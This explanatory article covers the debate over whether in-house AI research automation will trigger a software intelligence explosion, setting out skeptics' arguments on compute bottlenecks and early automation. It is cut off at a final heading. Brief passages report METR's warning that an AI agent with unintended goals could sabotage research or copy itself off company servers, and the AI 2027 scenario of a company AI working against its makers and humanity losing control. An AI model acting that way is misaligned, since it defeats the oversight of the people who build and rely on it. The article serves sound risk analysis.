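# Skeptics of rapid AI research automation and the risk from AI used inside companies

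## The case for treating internal use as the main danger, and who doubts it

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, usually before anyone outside the company can use those models. Some researchers regard this private use as the most serious near-term danger from AI, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress so much that the people who could check it can't keep up. Others, chiefly Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, doubt that progress will accelerate that soon or in that way.

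Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Examples include an engineer having an unreleased model write training code and a team leaving a few hundred AI agents to run tests overnight. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the people who design, code, run and interpret AI experiments. Full automation means that this work needs no human researcher.

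A software intelligence explosion, also called a software-only singularity, is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the name to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines. In such an explosion, each AI system builds the next. This cycle is faster with software than with chips because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

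### The argument in four premises

Those who worry most about internal deployment put their case in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI companies will automate AI research in-house.
2. This will speed up AI progress greatly, without more chips.
3. The strongest AI systems will therefore exist in private, well ahead of the released ones.
4. Outsiders will have too little time, or too little sight of what is happening, to respond.

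If all four hold, safety rules that apply when a model goes on sale come too late, because the most capable systems would already have spent months building their successors inside a handful of companies.

The most prominent recent statement of the case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a warning dated 28 September 2026. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess the evidence and ask governments to prepare. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper came from a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

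Chan and colleagues rely on figures from the companies to support premise 1, the move to automate research in-house. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August that figure had reached 26%. The 26% matters more to the premise than the 80%, since writing code is only one part of research. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. They expect AI research to be automated early partly because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's and stand to gain a great deal over their competitors. Tentative extrapolations put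 the automation of months-long AI research projects at around mid-2028.

Premise 2, the great speed-up without more chips, depends on a feedback loop in which better models act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then makes better models. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could sustain the equivalent of millions of researchers.

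Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative research input multiplies efficiency by about 2.8. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce also grows by a factor of about 2.8. Because the workforce has grown more than cumulative research input, the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.6 with each doubling of research input, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows.

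Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

"Nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. The warning lists several things that might: experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can last three months or more however skilled its designers are. It calls the evidence on computing power mixed and says that direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs is lacking. It therefore claims only that there is a coherent path to an explosion, consistent with measurements so far, and that the stakes justify preparing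 for it.

Premise 3, that the strongest systems will exist in private, follows mostly by arithmetic. Suppose a company uses each new model for six months before releasing it. At the present pace, the public is six months behind. If progress were ten times faster, the public would be behind by what now takes five years. The gap would grow this much even if companies became no more secretive, and an intense race might give them reasons to hold models back for longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that develop them. It says these systems may match or surpass human abilities by 2030, and therefore treats internal deployment as a key source of both benefits and risks.

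Two concerns support premise 4, that outsiders would be unable to respond. The first is that they may not know what is happening. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify what companies should report, so a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. The second is that outsiders may not have enough time to act. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within the company, and society's ability to understand what is going on. If progress became ten times faster, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would fall behind by twenty years of progress at today's pace. Those who give the warning therefore emphasize acting beforehand. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*,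 GovAI's summary of the warning for policymakers, proposes, among other measures, embedding auditors in AI companies and setting a speed limit on capabilities growth.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how the four premises might play out together. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to speed up its own research. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a model that codes better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it. Overall algorithmic progress is only about four times faster than it would be with humans alone, because coding is not the only bottleneck. In September, a successor raises the factor to about fifty. The public has seen only weaker models when it learns from a leaked memo that the company's best system may be working against its makers. By then,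 OpenBrain and a government committee have only weeks to decide whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races on and humanity loses control to its AI systems, and another in which it slows down and a few people keep control.

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, so it cannot serve as evidence for the premises, but it does show how much the argument depends on premise 2. Without the factor of fifty, the leak would reveal a company whose internal AI is a few months ahead of its products, which is roughly the situation regulators already face.

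Some concerns about internal deployment do not depend on AI research speeding up. In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, pointed out that companies were treating models as safe until release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists harms that testing before release cannot catch. Thieves can steal a model from the company's servers, employees can misuse it in secret, and an AI agent with goals its makers did not intend can sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. METR adds that labs make matters worse by developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. Faster progress would aggravate all of these dangers.

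### The skeptics and their opponents

Erdil, Besiroglu and their frequent co-author Matthew Barnett mainly dispute premises 1 and 2. They doubt that AI research will be automated early, arguing that research is harder to automate than it looks and that AI will take over much ordinary work first. They also doubt that AI progress could speed up greatly on a fixed supply of chips, arguing that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and that experiments need computing power. They say less against the last two premises, and hardly need to, because a large private lead and a helpless public would both result from a sudden acceleration inside a company. If progress stays tied to the building of chips and data centres, the lead stays at months, and outsiders can watch the construction.

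All three men worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks for it. Besiroglu co-founded it. In 2025 they left to found Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces and grading systems for training and testing AI agents. Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) introduced him as a researcher there in November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Besiroglu has moved there too. His LinkedIn profile dates the move to August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Business Insider report. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly also moved to DeepMind, and the company continues under a new chief executive. The Sina item does not mention Barnett, and it is unclear where he works now.

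The disagreement is partly among colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models that Besiroglu and Erdil wrote with Ho, whose later estimates of r support the case for an explosion. They also cite work by Besiroglu and others on when AI companies will run short of internet text. The skeptics do not speak for Epoch AI. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, where Erdil and Barnett published part of their case, carries its writers' own views, and Epoch's staff disagree with one another about how fast AI will advance.

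Two organisations have done the most to answer them. Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies how the world could navigate a transition to very advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, its researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the challenges such a transition would bring, from AI takeover to new ways of concentrating power. Another Forethought researcher, Tom Davidson, co-wrote the September warning. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, published *AI 2027* and a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

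Erdil and Besiroglu take AI's economic potential seriously. In a 2023 review of the arguments, they concluded that once AI can substitute broadly for human labour, it could plausibly raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though they thought high confidence premature. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) quotes Mechanize's long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy." The skeptics expect AI to end up doing nearly all work. They expect this to happen through broad automation, with AI taking over ordinary jobs across the whole economy as investment in chips, data and robots grows, so they don't expect any laboratory to suddenly get decades ahead of everyone else.

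By late 2026 the two camps disagreed mainly about degree. Patel expected a debate when he brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for his podcast, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. Erdil described the software-only singularity in terms its believers would accept. In this scenario, better AI systems use a fixed pool of computing power more efficiently, in a loop that continues for many orders of magnitude before it stops, delivering perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in this scenario and puts its chance in the next few years below 50%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think society needs a plan either way.

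Both sides have money at stake. Mechanize sells tools for automating ordinary jobs, so its founders had a business reason to believe that the value lies in broad automation and that such automation will not end in a sudden loss of control. Investors valued the company at $500 million in 2026, and SiliconANGLE relayed reports that Google was discussing a deal of around $1.5 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff. Erdil and Besiroglu now work for one of the companies whose internal use of AI is under debate.

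The warning's authors have their own ties to AI companies. Pachocki and Clark hold senior posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, Eric Horvitz works at Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek lists Anthropic among his affiliations. A company looks more attractive to investors if people believe its models are about to transform the world, and it may also benefit if new rules burden its rivals more than itself. The paper raises a similar concern about regulation, warning that badly made rules could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. But several of its proposals would bind the authors' own employers, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. A more awkward problem is that most of the public data on how far AI research automation has gone comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

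## Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the acceleration

The claim that AI could speed up its own progress without more chips depends on r, the returns to software research. The feedback loop accelerates only if r is above 1, which means the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept this model within its limits, and they supplied much of the data for it. While at Epoch AI, they estimated r for several kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives their central values, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. The value for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett conclude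 that an explosion is about as likely as not if research effort is the only input, but they think other inputs most likely matter too.

### Why research might need chips as well as ideas

Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes compute. A company that automated its research overnight would have a vast number of AI researchers waiting for the same chips. They could choose their experiments better and waste less compute. Skeptics argue that after those improvements, the number of experiments the chips could run would limit progress, and the same number would produce less progress each year because ideas get harder to find.

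The skeptics' main evidence is that computing power and software progress have grown at similar rates. Erdil and Barnett point out in an Epoch AI article that, among software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at around 3 to 4 times a year. Besiroglu told Patel, in an interview soon after Mechanize was founded, that traditional software improves by about 30% a year, roughly in step with chips. AI software did the same until the deep learning era, when both sped up. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil replied that a lack of either computing power or research effort can hold progress back, so a well-run laboratory can beat a rich one that wastes its chips. That would explain OpenAI's success, but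 it doesn't show that growth in computing power caused the software progress. Investment could have driven both trends, since investors who paid for more chips also paid for more researchers.

Besiroglu also observed that new algorithms come mostly from companies with many chips, rarely from universities, and that several of the biggest ideas were about using hardware better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, let developers use more chips in parallel. FlashAttention is a faster way to run one of the transformer's core operations. This evidence is also weak, because the companies with the most chips also pay researchers the most.

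Ideas that help only at large scale give the skeptics better support. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho discusses experiments that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design. In a training run of 10^15 operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two ideas, which became more valuable because companies kept building bigger models. If the companies had stopped doing so, much of this "software progress" would never have appeared. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has said that many innovations look good in small tests and then fail in large ones.

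The trend line extends across five orders of magnitude that nobody tested, and Ho treats it with caution. Ho also thinks software progress has been closer to 10 times a year than 3, which would raise r several-fold. Ho leaves the net effect open but leans towards strong bottlenecks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest another reading in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Companies may have found ideas that suit huge training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ideas that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

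### How hard the bottleneck could bite

To see how much a shortage of chips would matter, Davidson restates the objection with a standard economic formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour. α, between 0 and 1, is the initial weight on compute. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can raise Y only towards a ceiling.

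With K = 1 and α = 0.5, today's labour (L = 1) gives today's speed of 1. With ρ = −0.4 and ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.40, the bracket is about 0.70, and the speed is 0.70^(−2.5), or about 2.4 times today's. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's.

| Labour, with chips fixed | Speed if ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | Speed if ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | Speed if ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
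|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The skeptics Erdil and Barnett took their value for σ from Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. That makes ρ = 1 − 1/0.7 ≈ −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Erdil and Barnett wrote that a σ of 0.7 would make an explosion fizzle before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell where they got "tenfold", but there is a simple way to arrive at it. Suppose r is 1, and each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given effort can sustain. Progress that started at 5.7 times today's pace would then slow to today's pace once efficiency had risen 5.7-fold.

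The ceilings are very sensitive to α, which Davidson treats as a detail. If a company spends its research budget well, α should equal the share spent on compute, which Ho and Parker Whitfill put at about two thirds for OpenAI. With α at two thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. If companies are shorter of good researchers than their budgets suggest, α is smaller and the ceilings are higher.

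### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so chips would become a serious constraint only after a few orders of magnitude of progress. One of his reasons is that the factory figure comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be nearer zero, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. These arguments are good reason to distrust the 0.7 figure, but they give no reason to expect a mild bottleneck rather than a severe one, and Erdil and Barnett had themselves said that no good estimate for AI research existed.

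Factory estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, which Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of average. That is above the ceiling of 5.7 that unlimited average researchers would reach at ρ = −0.4. The guess and the factory figure can both be right only if better researchers can do something that more researchers can't, such as getting more out of each experiment. That is plausible, and it would mean that the ceiling rises as AI gets smarter, though eight guesses are weak evidence of how far.

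Better software also lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, which each use perhaps 1% of a company's compute, and that better software does not increase their number. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that if the skeptic were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

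Ho's analysis makes the historical point less decisive. If much of the measured progress came from training ever larger models, the growth in model size could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas, and that growth would stop on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson puts more weight on how low the implied caps on progress are. Published estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. The researchers could shrink their experiments, stop the bad ones early and tune every part of the system. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. But the two sides disagree about how fast unlimited AI researchers could go on today's chips, so relying on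 an intuition about the cap comes close to assuming the answer. Davidson grants that a skeptic could accept a low cap.

His last main reply is that AI can improve by several routes, and one that needs little compute would be enough. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, have models generate their own training data, or improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. However, some routes may offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already reach 50% efficiency, they can improve only twofold. The same paper reports a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while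 returns to spending on human labour declined much less. More capable agents may get further.

These replies weaken the figure of 0.7 more than they support Davidson's own range. But the skeptics need the bottleneck to be severe. With a mild one, at ρ = −0.2, progress can't accelerate forever, yet a thousandfold increase in labour would still make it ten times faster for a while. That is the speed-up that people worried about internal deployment have in mind.

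### Estimates from surveys and company records

Kokotajlo also asked AI researchers how they would manage with less compute. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that the researchers expected to make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports the result as 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. In both versions, compute matters less than it does in the formula. With α = 0.5 and a thirtieth of the compute, the formula predicts about 11% of normal progress at ρ = −0.4, and only 18% even at ρ = 0.

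Erdil answered that a researcher who loses computing power still learns from everyone who has kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole company, let alone the whole industry, has thirty times less compute. The objection is strong because in an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, every AI researcher would be short of compute at once and would have no better-equipped researchers to learn from.

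Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, which suggests that one input can easily replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which would mean there is no hard bottleneck.

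When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got the opposite result. Frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't replace these experiments with anything else. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

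Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Still, the reversal shows that the disagreement depends almost entirely on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

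Even at σ = 1, where the formula has no ceiling, the need for compute raises the value of r required to sustain the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimated this effect using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. With compute weighted at two thirds, research input grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1. But with chips fixed, better AI adds only to the labour part of that input, so the relevant r is a third as large, about 0.3. The same correction lowers their estimates from counts of published papers, whose central values all drop from above 1 to below it. On these figures, the loop fades even without a ceiling.

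Davidson and Tom Houlden also assume σ = 1 and correct for compute in their model for Forethought, but their median r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. One difference is that they allow for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. The least measured part of the dispute is how much a smarter researcher can learn from the same experiments.

### A direct test of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a value for σ by measuring the loop's current strength. Two of them work at METR, which wants to know whether to expect an acceleration because its risk assessments depend on how capable future AI will be. They multiply r by two other numbers: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the number of chips and staff stays fixed.

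Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks. With r at 1 and the effect of software on capability at 6.5, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude in 2026, which works out at about 9% a point over those 16 points. That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

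The gap between 9% and 15% is a less reliable margin than it looks. The calculation assumes that software efficiency triples each year. If Ho is right that it rises tenfold, r increases to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. But research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. The method also captures only current conditions, whereas a chip shortage would show up later, as each gain in capability increased research effort by less and less.

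*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit that the usual models leave out. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful things at the same time. A training run consists partly of steps that must happen in order, and more chips don't reduce the number of those steps. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell still expects automation to speed up research greatly. But whether research keeps accelerating would depend on how quickly AI improves the tools for dividing up the work, which hardly anyone has studied.

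### What would settle it

The table above shows why past data can't be used to settle the disagreement. With ten times the labour, the three values of ρ give predicted speeds of 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2, which are too close to tell apart in noisy records. With a thousand times the labour, the predicted speeds are 4.9, 10 and 32, but companies almost never expand one input that far without the other, because it would be wasteful. Besiroglu told Patel that some laboratories do give their training teams different numbers of people and chips, but they have not published the results, and he doubted the differences were large enough to be very informative.

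Someone would therefore have to create the imbalance on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams inside an AI company randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. AI agents could replace the human researchers to save money. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though Erdil's objection to personal guesses would apply again. A decisive experiment would have to give some teams hundreds or thousands of times more labour than others with the same compute, stop teams from borrowing one another's results, and check that their discoveries still worked in a large training run. Trammell suggests a related test of the limits of working in parallel: give larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on one problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently.

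*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is pessimistic about running such experiments in the next year or two. AI systems probably can't yet carry out the whole research cycle, so their returns would diminish even if a more capable successor's would not. A disappointing result would therefore give neither side a reason to change its view. If agents on fixed chips kept speeding up progress as their numbers grew a thousandfold, skeptics would find that result much harder to explain away.

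## Whether AI research will be automated early

The dispute over chips is about what happens once AI does all the research. The skeptics doubt that this will happen early, because a researcher's job requires so many abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs.

### What a researcher's job involves

People tend to describe a job by its most recognisable task. Erdil's example, in his April 2025 interview with Patel, was the travel agent. Booking flights and hotels takes only a small part of an agent's time, so software that books flights doesn't replace the agent. Erdil thinks research is similar. AI systems do well on tests such as METR's, but such tests have to use compact tasks with a clear measure of success, whereas a researcher at an AI company works in a very large code base, often from vague instructions. Besiroglu added that AI was much worse at seeing which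 small steps in a messy project would make a large advance possible later. A person who does well on the tests probably has these other abilities too, but an AI system may not.

In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett tried to estimate how much of medical scientists' work needs only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code. Of the 14 tasks that O*NET, a database of occupations, lists for the job, they counted six that do, including writing papers and applying for grants. Only one of those six is among the job's five most important tasks.

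But medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research. Several of the other eight tasks involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, which AI research doesn't. The tasks relevant to both are planning studies, keeping a long project on course, working with colleagues and operating ordinary software. Erdil (2025) argues more narrowly, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, that automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. This claim suits AI research better. Erdil also concedes that these arguments against a software explosion are "not very strong", partly because nobody knows how complex a researcher's job is.

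Critics see several reasons why AI research could still be automated earlier than most other desk jobs. AI researchers earn a great deal, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. Raw intelligence may matter more in research than in most work. Failures also matter less in research because a company can discard many bad ideas to get one good one, and few regulations require a human to do the work. These reasons affect which job is automated first once AI can nearly do several of them. They don't give AI any ability it lacks, so they don't refute Erdil's point about full automation.

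A stronger objection from the critics is that Erdil and Barnett mostly treat a job as either automated or not, and say little about people and AI working together. A company whose staff still do a tenth of the work might already be making progress much faster than before.

### Moravec's paradox and the cost of an AI worker

The skeptics' view of which abilities will come late rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers long before they could do things any child can. Besiroglu attributes this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and perception but very little time to improve human ability at chess or algebra. People are therefore bad at chess and algebra in absolute terms, and a machine can overtake them easily.

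Erdil also argues that if AI first takes over the tasks people do worst, its advantage should shrink with each new task. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Newer systems also generate long chains of reasoning before each answer or action, which uses more computing power. Erdil therefore expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace.

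An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, fits this expectation fairly well. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. That is cheap for a researcher, but the price advantage is far smaller than a calculator's over a person doing arithmetic.

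The argument about cost matters less for AI research than for the economy as a whole. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and that all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21. Those chips would have matched only four million brains, far too few to do the world's remote work. But an AI company employs only thousands of researchers, and matching 10,000 of them would have taken 0.25% of the chips. If AI workers are scarce and expensive at first, companies also have more reason to use them where human pay is highest, including in AI research.

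### Where the economic value lies

Erdil and Barnett argue that automating ordinary work would create more value than automating research, because research contributed little to past growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and a similar amount to public research, together about 20% of the total. About half came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more and better equipment. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

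On this view, AI progress speeds up through the wider economy, as investors put part of the extra output into chips, power stations and data centres. Wide use also produces data. Erdil told Patel that companies had trained their models on text people had put on the internet over 30 years, and that teaching AI new skills would probably take new data on a similar scale. The most efficient way to collect it may be to use AI in many places and record what happens.

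Critics answer that the use of AI that adds the most to the economy may not come first or matter most. A government that fears its rivals may care more about automating research on AI, chips and weapons than about automating shops. Automated research on chip technology could also create its own feedback loop, even if the rest of the economy is not yet automated.

The historical figures may not apply to AI companies for another reason. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, which is one reason firms do so little. An AI company that improves its own unreleased model keeps much more of the benefit, at least for a while. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies that automating ordinary office work would be more profitable than automating research. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended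 AI research* describes automating AI research as the goal of the leading laboratories, though it is skeptical about how close they are. The economic case is a good argument about where most growth will come from, but it doesn't establish what companies will automate first.

### What AI companies have measured

Helen Toner and others at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, held a workshop on how to interpret the growing use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two readings. Some observers see the first steps towards full automation, while others see an ordinary extension of the tools that programmers have always built. Erdil and Barnett hold something close to the second view. They wrote in 2025 that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming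 in research, but science had not dramatically sped up.

AI has since taken over far more of the programming. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the company's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then 75%. At Anthropic, where the share is over 80%, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

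METR (2026) tried to measure experimentally how much AI tools from late 2025 sped up open-source developers. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study needed about 18% less time with the tools, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed about 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones that AI helps most. The result is therefore weak evidence against a large uplift, but it does not support a fourfold one either.

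Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software shipped. AI companies may use the tools better than typical firms do, but Anthropic has run into a similar problem, with its engineers now producing code faster than people can review it.

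In October, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. Google's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September. However, only 11.9% of the requests to merge code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

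The claim that most changes still need a human comes from the remaining 88%. That category includes changes that took three short instructions as well as changes that an engineer largely rewrote, so the figure shows that people are still involved but doesn't measure how much of their time the work takes.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true, although the second sounds like a reversal. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu was explaining the release of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and did not claim that this process runs on its own. Faster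 releases don't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. Ideas may also have become harder to find, so that Google now needs AI's help to keep up its old pace. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that would distinguish between these possibilities.

### How fast coding can leave research slow

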